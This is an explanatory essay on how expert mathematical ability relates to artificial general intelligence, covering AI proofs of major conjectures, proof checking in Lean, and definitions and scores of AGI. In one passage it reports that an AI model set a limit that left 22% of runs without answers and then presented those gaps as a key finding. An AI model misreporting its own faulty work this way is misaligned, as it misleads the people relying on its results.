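# Is expert mathematical ability necessary, sufficient or orthogonal to artificial general intelligence?

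## What would it mean for expert mathematics to be necessary, sufficient or orthogonal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. People who study it disagree about how it relates to expert mathematical ability, which is the ability to do what professional research mathematicians do, above all prove new results. One view is that AGI does not require this ability. Most people could not follow a research paper in mathematics, let alone write one, but they are still the standard example of general intelligence because they hold jobs, learn new trades and notice when a plan has gone wrong. If a person can be generally intelligent without expert mathematics, a machine presumably can too. The opposing view is that an intellect far above the human level should be able to solve the problems that defeat human mathematicians, and that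 one that could not would hardly count as far above the human level.

Conversely, a machine can be very good at mathematics and unreliable elsewhere. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Less than a month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported on giving leading AI models the routine work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models under study so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers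 as a key finding about those models. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as failure, since a person would still have to find and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of these two, met this standard.

Claude and GPT-6 Astra are language models. Developers first train them to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Their theorems raise a question about general intelligence that pocket calculators never did, partly because nobody built these models only for mathematics.

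### AGI and superintelligence

There is no consensus on what AGI means (Goldfeder, 2026), and whether it requires expert mathematics depends largely on whom a definition compares the AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, who is usually not a research mathematician. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is more demanding, requiring an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. A system could still meet that definition while doing mathematics badly, because it would not have to match experts at every task.

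Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Mathematics is a cognitive field, and many others depend on it, so expert mathematical ability is almost part of the definition. The word "virtually" allows exceptions, but it would be very odd for a system to outdo the best physicists and engineers while failing at the mathematics they use.

Expert mathematics could therefore be optional for AGI but close to necessary for superintelligence, and people who argue about machine intelligence often confuse AGI with superintelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature*, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, in an article for their university, UC San Diego, reports their complaint that critics expect an AGI to know everything and solve every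 problem, which no individual human can do. A critic who won't call a machine AGI until it has settled every great conjecture is asking for something closer to superintelligence.

### From school exercises to new theories

"Good at mathematics" can describe a quick schoolchild or the inventor of a new branch of the subject. The lower end of this range covers school exercises, such as solving a quadratic equation, and contest problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says that the high-school contests common in AI testing require knowledge of an advanced school curriculum and the patience for fairly long calculations, and that the time limit is a large part of the difficulty for humans. In 2025 an OpenAI language model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for school students. A year earlier, according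 to Scientific American, such systems had struggled with elementary mathematics.

Research-level questions with known answers still require a professional's training. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that FrontierMath is a collection of exceptionally hard problems of this kind, which take professional mathematicians hours. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Known answers make scoring easy, but they also limit what a high score can show, because whoever set the question has already found one that has a solution and stated it clearly. Outside a benchmark, people often do not know what the problem is or whether anyone can solve it, and they have to judge when to give up. Leakage is another concern, because OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to its questions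 while building o3, an earlier model that did well on them.

An open problem is a mathematical question whose answer nobody yet knows. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them, asked in 1946 how many pairs of points placed on a flat surface can lie the same distance apart. He conjectured an answer, which OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its model had disproved (The Washington Post, 2026). Open problems vary greatly in depth. According to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that many Erdős problems are obscure and often straightforward, which suits an AI that can attempt a great number of them. Number theorists, by contrast, have built whole areas of their subject on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Solving either kind of problem produces a new result, but solving one like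 the Riemann hypothesis would be much better evidence of expertise than solving an obscure, straightforward one.

An open problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the argument itself. A formal proof makes this check mechanical, because every line is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines. For example, if the proof already contains the lines "P" and "P implies Q", the rule called modus ponens permits the line "Q". A program can confirm this step by matching symbols, whatever P and Q mean, as Wegner explains in a blog post on proof checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step this way. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* gives the example of a proof that arrives by post from a stranger. Telling brilliance from nonsense on paper would take hours of careful reading, but with a proof assistant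 the recipient would only need to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the organisations responsible for Lean announced by the next day that it had passed their checks.

Some of a mathematician's work comes before there is anything to prove, such as guessing that a statement might be true or finding the definition that makes a confused subject manageable. Bernhard Riemann made such a guess in 1859, now called the Riemann hypothesis. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found such a definition in the group, the abstract idea behind symmetry, and a whole theory grew from it. In June 2026 The Washington Post still listed choosing interesting questions among the tasks that AI had not mastered. It relayed a comparison with geology,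 where one could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but the question is probably not interesting. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof worth the name also gives people insight. Anyone who considers good questions, conjectures and definitions central to mathematical expertise will be slower to call an AI an expert than someone who counts theorems.

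### Three possible relations

A necessary condition is something without which a thing cannot exist or cannot be what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet may have both and no people. A sufficient condition guarantees that the thing it is sufficient for holds. Traditionally, a Cockney is anyone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, so being born there is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

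Expert mathematics is necessary for AGI if nothing can be an AGI without it. A system that could not do research mathematics would then not be an AGI, however well it did everything else. Expert mathematics is sufficient for AGI if anything that has it is an AGI, whatever its other shortcomings. Necessity is the claim that G implies M, and sufficiency is the claim that M implies G, where G means "is an AGI" and M means "is an expert mathematician". Either can be true without the other. One real AGI that is not an expert mathematician would refute necessity, and one real expert mathematician that is not an AGI would refute sufficiency. Proving either claim is harder, because even a hundred systems that fit the claim don't rule out an exception.

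Expert mathematics and AGI are orthogonal in the strict sense if every combination of having or lacking each is possible, which means that expert mathematics is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. In a weaker, statistical sense, they are orthogonal if they are uncorrelated across existing systems. Writers on AI safety also use the term "orthogonality thesis", which *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) connects with the idea that intelligence is separable from goals. That thesis is about a system's goals and implies nothing about its mathematical ability.

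Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations:

| | Expert mathematician | Not an expert mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| **Generally intelligent** | A human research mathematician, such as Terence Tao | Most educated adults |
| **Not generally intelligent** | Disputed: the leading language models of late 2026 | A pocket calculator |

Most educated adults have general intelligence, in the ordinary sense, without expert mathematical ability. This refutes the claim that such ability is necessary for AGI only if AGI means the breadth of one ordinary person. A definition that requires a machine to match the experts in every field would exclude most educated adults too. A machine that had general intelligence without expert mathematical ability would be a more persuasive counterexample, and on the view of Chen and colleagues one nearly existed. When they declared in February 2026 that language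 models were generally intelligent, those models could win olympiad medals but had solved only isolated open problems.

Whether expert mathematical ability is sufficient for AGI depends on the disputed cell. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, denies that AGI has arrived, arguing that an AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work for months. But if Claude needed an expert's guidance, it is also less clearly an expert mathematician in its own right, and so less clearly a counterexample to sufficiency. A system that does only mathematics would be a clearer counterexample. Slashdot mentions one candidate, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that helps to put proofs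 into formal language. If such a system could prove new results across mathematics and do nothing else, few people would call it general, and sufficiency would fail without a dispute over definitions.

### Evidence, learning and correlation

Something can be good evidence of AGI without being part of its definition. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. Miners took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds first. A collapsed canary was excellent evidence of gas, but it was not part of the definition of gas.

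A sign of general intelligence is weaker the more often it appears without general intelligence. The creator of the prediction market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* recalls that people once thought grandmaster-level chess would require AGI, and admits to having thought the same, until recently, about solving whatever problems a team of Fields medallists (winners of one of the highest honours in mathematics) could solve. In the discussion beneath Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that an enormous look-up table could in principle return the right reply to every typed message and have no intelligence. We infer intelligence from a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them, and we lack that background for a machine. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors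 of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, without showing any flexible reasoning beyond that task. A theorem can still be evidence of general intelligence, but the same theorem may tell us less about a machine than about a student.

It also matters whether a system must already have a skill or only be able to acquire it. Someone who has never studied Mandarin is no less intelligent for it. According to Bennett's summary, the computer scientist François Chollet treats intelligence as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills. On that view, a system ignorant of mathematics could still be an AGI if it could learn the subject about as well as a person can. Requiring an AGI to be able to become a mathematician is weaker than requiring it to be one already. The weaker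 requirement is also harder to refute by pointing to ordinary adults, since some of them might have become mathematicians with the right teaching. It is uncertain how many could have, and how much time and teaching "able" should allow. Chollet's view also gives a reason to doubt that expert mathematical ability is sufficient, because a system may have needed an immense amount of training to learn mathematics and still be slow to learn anything else.

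Finally, two things can be strongly correlated even if neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. Some non-smokers get lung cancer and many smokers never do, yet smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated. Mathematical and general ability in AI may be related in the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical benchmarks but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A gap this small between two models near the top in both fields is weak evidence that the abilities are independent.

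### How mathematics can be a step toward AGI

Mathematics could be a step toward AGI without being part of it, if the work of making AI good at mathematics also helps to make it good at other things. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck makes roughly this case in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Mathematical problems are clearly stated and their answers can be checked, so researchers can tell whether a change in training has worked. Bubeck says the training methods are general and progress in other sciences should follow. He also measures progress by how long a model can sustain a line of thought, which has gone from minutes to days or even a week in two years, and that ability would be useful well outside mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test, including the work of making AI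 better at making AI.

If they are right, mathematics was a step towards AGI even if the resulting AGI never proves a theorem. Another laboratory might still reach AGI by training on something else. The claim is about cause and effect, so it depends on whether methods and skills from mathematics carry over to other work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before the major proofs of autumn 2026, doubted that they do. They saw the Erdős solutions of the time as rapid search and recombination of known techniques, with little sign of a general way of solving problems. The results at Epoch suggest where the carry-over might be weakest. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that called for judgment, where automatic checks are also hardest to write.

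## How good is AI at mathematics now?

*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) dates AI's rapid progress in mathematics to the middle of 2025. That summer, language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They still could not answer most research-level questions. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%.

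In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved before. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports this, along with Epoch's judgment that the tier was saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure improvement. The two scores do not come from quite the same test, but the revision could hardly explain such a large rise. Open problems are now a better measure of progress than benchmarks, and they also remove the worry about leaked answers.

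### Open problems from May to October 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture about equal distances. Williams (2026) describes this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge published a map that Claude had found and that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a given point. Keller conjectured that if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, the map never sends two different points to the same place, so one can always work back from the output to the input. The determinant of Claude's map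 is −2 at every point, yet the map sends three different points to the same place. Checking this takes only routine calculation. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that it would still be nice "to be able to tell a story" about the result.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, said at the time that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, a limit it overcame before the end of the year. A proof that long needs hundreds of steps, and language models had tended to cover the gaps between steps with plausible filler.

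On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. The equations date from the 19th century and describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had not known whether singularities could form, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering $1 million for a solution.

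Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how much of the approach already existed. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked out how to combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the prize problem requires the forcing, the outside push on the fluid from something like gravity or a propeller, to be smooth. Each layer needed only a smooth push, but the pushes did not add up to a smooth one. The remaining task was to find a sequence of layers whose total push was smooth.

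OpenAI gave this problem to about 10,000 agents, AI systems that work through many steps by themselves. The agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, which confirmed it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars. The company's mathematicians chose the problem and directed the effort, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Millennium problem with the help of AI. The parties dispute the credit, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

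The agents therefore completed a strategy that people had invented. This is a smaller achievement than solving the problem from scratch, but the two people who knew the strategy best had been stuck on the missing step. Human mathematicians also do much of their good work by finishing what others started.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, 377 by Quanta Magazine's count and 706 by Williams's. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the full hypothesis, every zero of this function, apart from some trivial ones, lies on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. If so, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. The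 quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows zeros off the line but keeps them at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could occur.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that even this weaker statement would require them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and other number theorists had worked through the argument within two weeks, so in this case people could follow what the AI had done.

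Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

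### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a letter explaining how it was found. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Mowshowitz, who quotes the letter, notes that its timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks.

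Alpöge had prepared for much longer. In a passage in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might matter. He describes his part in the proof as choosing the direction. He had Claude and himself try to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to the right analogous situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

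He gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each one. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Derivatives detect the repeats. For example, x² has a double zero at 0 because both x² and its derivative, 2x, are zero there. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear how to use this method on the primes.

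Alpöge and Claude considered theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of theta lifts could imitate a repeated zero, with one lift for each repeat. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so that the construction grows with the size of the problem. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments.

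The letter is the best evidence of who did what, but it was written by one of the participants, who works for the company that makes Claude. If it is accurate, Claude did more than fill in details, because the length of the chain is a central idea of the proof. Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof without an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knew a lot about AI. The two accounts are compatible, since Alpöge says he found the situation in which Claude's ideas would work.

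In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis on request and failed, but had found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, Claude succeeded. OpenAI had published its October results in between, so this rough comparison does not isolate Alpöge's contribution.

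### Checking 17 million lines

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had read all of it. They trusted it because of the checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The vetting mattered because a correct proof of the wrong statement would not prove the hypothesis. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines without errors.

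The remaining risk was that the proof relied, perhaps by accident, on a flaw in Lean itself. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, therefore checked the proof too. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound. All of them worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

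Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. According to Williams, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Few long proofs by human mathematicians have passed such a strict test.

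On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed the same kinds of checks a day later. Claude's original proof was more than 200 times as long, which suggests that it was very untidy. Its length is therefore a poor guide to how much mathematics the theorem requires. Buckmaster similarly told readers that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him, on the Euler equations, was "the most horrendous I have ever read".

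### Is proving theorems the same as understanding mathematics?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that AI companies harm the subject when they use famous problems as a benchmark.

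Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding. When people had to find every proof themselves, whoever solved such a problem nearly always understood something new and could teach it to others. Buzzard describes understanding as making a result "fit in your brain", so that you could produce it again from the idea. For example, someone who knows that two odd numbers never multiply to an even one can reject, without a calculator, the claim that 131 times 137 is four million. A calculator gives the right product without explaining why it must be odd. The medallists worry that AI could produce many right answers that similarly lack an explanation.

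De Toffoli and Duede develop this worry by arguing that a proof differs from other evidence because a reader can in principle go through it alone and come to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. This works only if the reader can follow the proof. Historically, people who proved a theorem also had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then build on those ideas. A proof that nobody can read doesn't pass on any ideas, however many programs accept it, so on this view the Riemann proof had little value.

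The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, agrees that understanding is the goal, but not that Alpöge should have held the proof back until he understood all of it. The mathematician Brian Conrad had told The New York Times that releasing it in that state was "frankly completely outrageous". Calegari thinks this attitude belongs to a time when a proof could not exist without an author who understood it, which is no longer the case. In his view, the alternative to publishing was to throw the proof away, and people can start learning from it once they have it.

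A reader of Persiflage's post adds that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, even though nobody today understands the whole proof. This comparison supports the reply only partly, because humans wrote every part of that proof and understood the parts they wrote, while some steps of the Riemann proof may at first have had no human reader.

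Still, the reply is right about truth, since the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this gives people less than a readable proof would. But it is too early to call the triumph empty, because people may still be able to extract the ideas from the proof. Number theorists have already done this for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For the full hypothesis, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

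The dispute is also mostly about what people gain from AI proofs, which is separate from how able the AI is. A brilliant mathematician who wrote illegibly would be a poor colleague but still an expert. The suggestion of √X theta lifts was a new idea, expressed in terms that specialists understood at once, and it probably shouldn't count for less because the full proof is hard to read.

The mathematician Daniel Litt's essay *The End of Mathematics* (2026), based on a talk he gave at OpenAI in August, describes a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. Litt says expressly that this is a scenario, not a prediction. In it, universities continue to reward people for papers and solved conjectures, although AI has made both easy to produce. Mathematicians therefore keep giving AI conjectures until it happens to solve one, and nobody reads most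 of the results.

Litt saw early signs of this. Three groups had found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and colleagues had told him that they no longer discussed unfinished work because somebody else might use AI to complete it. In his scenario, AI also builds theories and makes conjectures from 2029 onwards. He fears that people will lose touch with mathematics even if AI becomes good at every part of it, so his fear is not a reason to doubt AI's ability.

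### Questions, definitions and theories

The better reason for doubt is that all the famous results of 2026 answer questions that people had asked. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that attempts to make machines ask questions had gone very badly, producing ones that were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the person who posed it, because it takes a brilliant mathematician to find the right question.

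Buzzard's remark in the same interview about long proofs was outdated within months, so his remark about questions may also be outdated. Claude's August result is a small sign of change, since nobody had asked for it and Claude identified it as worth reporting. But recognising a useful by-product is much easier than posing a question that mathematicians work on for 160 years. There is no comparable example of an AI inventing a definition or theory that mathematicians have adopted.

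Part of the reason may be that this kind of work takes longer to judge. Lean can confirm a proof in a day, but mathematicians find out whether a definition is fruitful only by using it, often for years. If an AI had proposed an excellent definition in the summer of 2026, few people would know by December. The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it would be for theorems.

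It is also unclear how much new theory the great proofs contain. In March, Terence Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The quasi-Riemann proof connected old ideas in new ways. Alpöge says one of the two ideas in the toy setting was already new and shocking. But Williams reports that the full proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

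### Expert at what, and with whose help?

AI solves contest problems and research-level questions with known answers at an expert level, without a mathematician's help. It now matches or exceeds the best mathematicians at proving and refuting open conjectures, at least in number theory and analysis. No mathematician has ever resolved as many well-known problems in six months as AI has, although it is unfair to compare one person with thousands of agents working in parallel.

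How independently AI works at this level varies with the problem. For Navier–Stokes, people chose the target and had already published a promising strategy, and the agents found the rest. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge was involved throughout and chose the line of attack. Persiflage cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill in directing it and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Giving the same model the same problem with and without an expert guide would be a cleaner test, but nobody has published such a comparison for a problem of this importance.

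AI qualifies as an expert mathematician if that means being able to prove important new theorems, though people usually choose the problem and sometimes the approach. Many human experts also work on problems that a supervisor or colleague suggested. AI has not yet shown that it meets a stricter definition, which also requires asking good questions and building theories that others can use.

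## Do definitions of AGI require expert mathematics?

Two early descriptions of AGI do not mention mathematics. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that could replace human intelligence almost anywhere an operation needed it. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The book described systems that could solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

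Most later definitions compare a machine with people. How much mathematics they require depends on who those people are and whether a machine can be bad at a few things and still qualify.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* comes closest to an exact answer because it turns the comparison with a well-educated adult into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results correlate. Mathematics is one of ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

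The mathematics score covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. In each area, a system earns 1% for a basic level and another 1% for proficiency. Proficiency means solving word problems in arithmetic, school-contest problems in algebra and geometry, undergraduate problems in probability, and problems with several variables in calculus.

One of the harder probability examples concerns an airline that has accepted 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming, independently of the rest. The plane is too small if at least four of those five come. Of the 32 equally likely combinations of who comes, five have exactly four of them coming and one has all five, so the probability is 6/32, or about 19%. A student might meet this question in a first university course.

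A system with full marks in mathematics and nothing else would score 10%. A research mathematician's skills would also earn 2% for deduction, under reasoning, and 1% for fast arithmetic, under speed, for a total of only 13%. A system with full marks in everything except mathematics would score 90%, so it would not be an AGI. Reaching the basic level in all five areas of mathematics would raise it to 95%, and proficiency would raise it to 100%. Ability beyond proficiency adds nothing, so a system that has proved the Riemann hypothesis gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that has mastered only contest problems and a first course in multivariable calculus.

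Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to measure abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined skills of all such people. Even so, the tests are harder than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many lawyers and doctors would fall short in mathematics because they could not solve contest geometry problems or remember any multivariable calculus.

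They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
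| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Mathematics accounts for 6 of the 30 points separating the two models. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the theorems that AI proved in 2026 could not raise a later model's score in that area. GPT-5's largest shortfall was in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, where it scored zero. The project's website lists scores for only these two models, so the systems that proved those theorems have no official score.

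Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reached this forecast by examining only the abilities in which models still fell short, such as visual processing and memory. It left out mathematics because models had already reached the human level. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident, but gave no new score.

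One objection to the total is that strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and applies the same principle to AI. A geometric mean is a simple way to do this. It multiplies the ten scores, each as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. A system that could do everything except mathematics would also score 0%. This makes basic mathematics more important, but expert mathematics still adds nothing to the score, because no system can get more than full marks.

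### Intelligence as success or learning

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more abstract definition in 2007. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this "universal intelligence" is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, the system that chooses actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight 2^(−K(μ))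 and adds up the results (Σ). An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments count for much more.

Mathematical tasks are one kind of environment among the infinitely many in this sum. For example, an environment might show the agent a statement in a formal language and reward it for a valid proof. An agent that failed in every environment like this would lose some of the total but could still have a high score. It would need to be good at proving theorems to get the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter's scale has no point at which AGI begins, so it does not make expert mathematics necessary for AGI.

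How much theorem proving counts is also partly arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for checking proofs, theorem-proving environments would have short programs and therefore a lot of weight. Bennett points out that a suitable choice of the underlying machine can make any software agent optimal. Nobody can calculate the exact score anyway, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment.

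Chollet's definition requires an AGI to be able to learn mathematics, but not to be an expert in it. It also builds on Kolmogorov complexity and measures how efficiently a system learns. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill in algebra, one after ten practice problems and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

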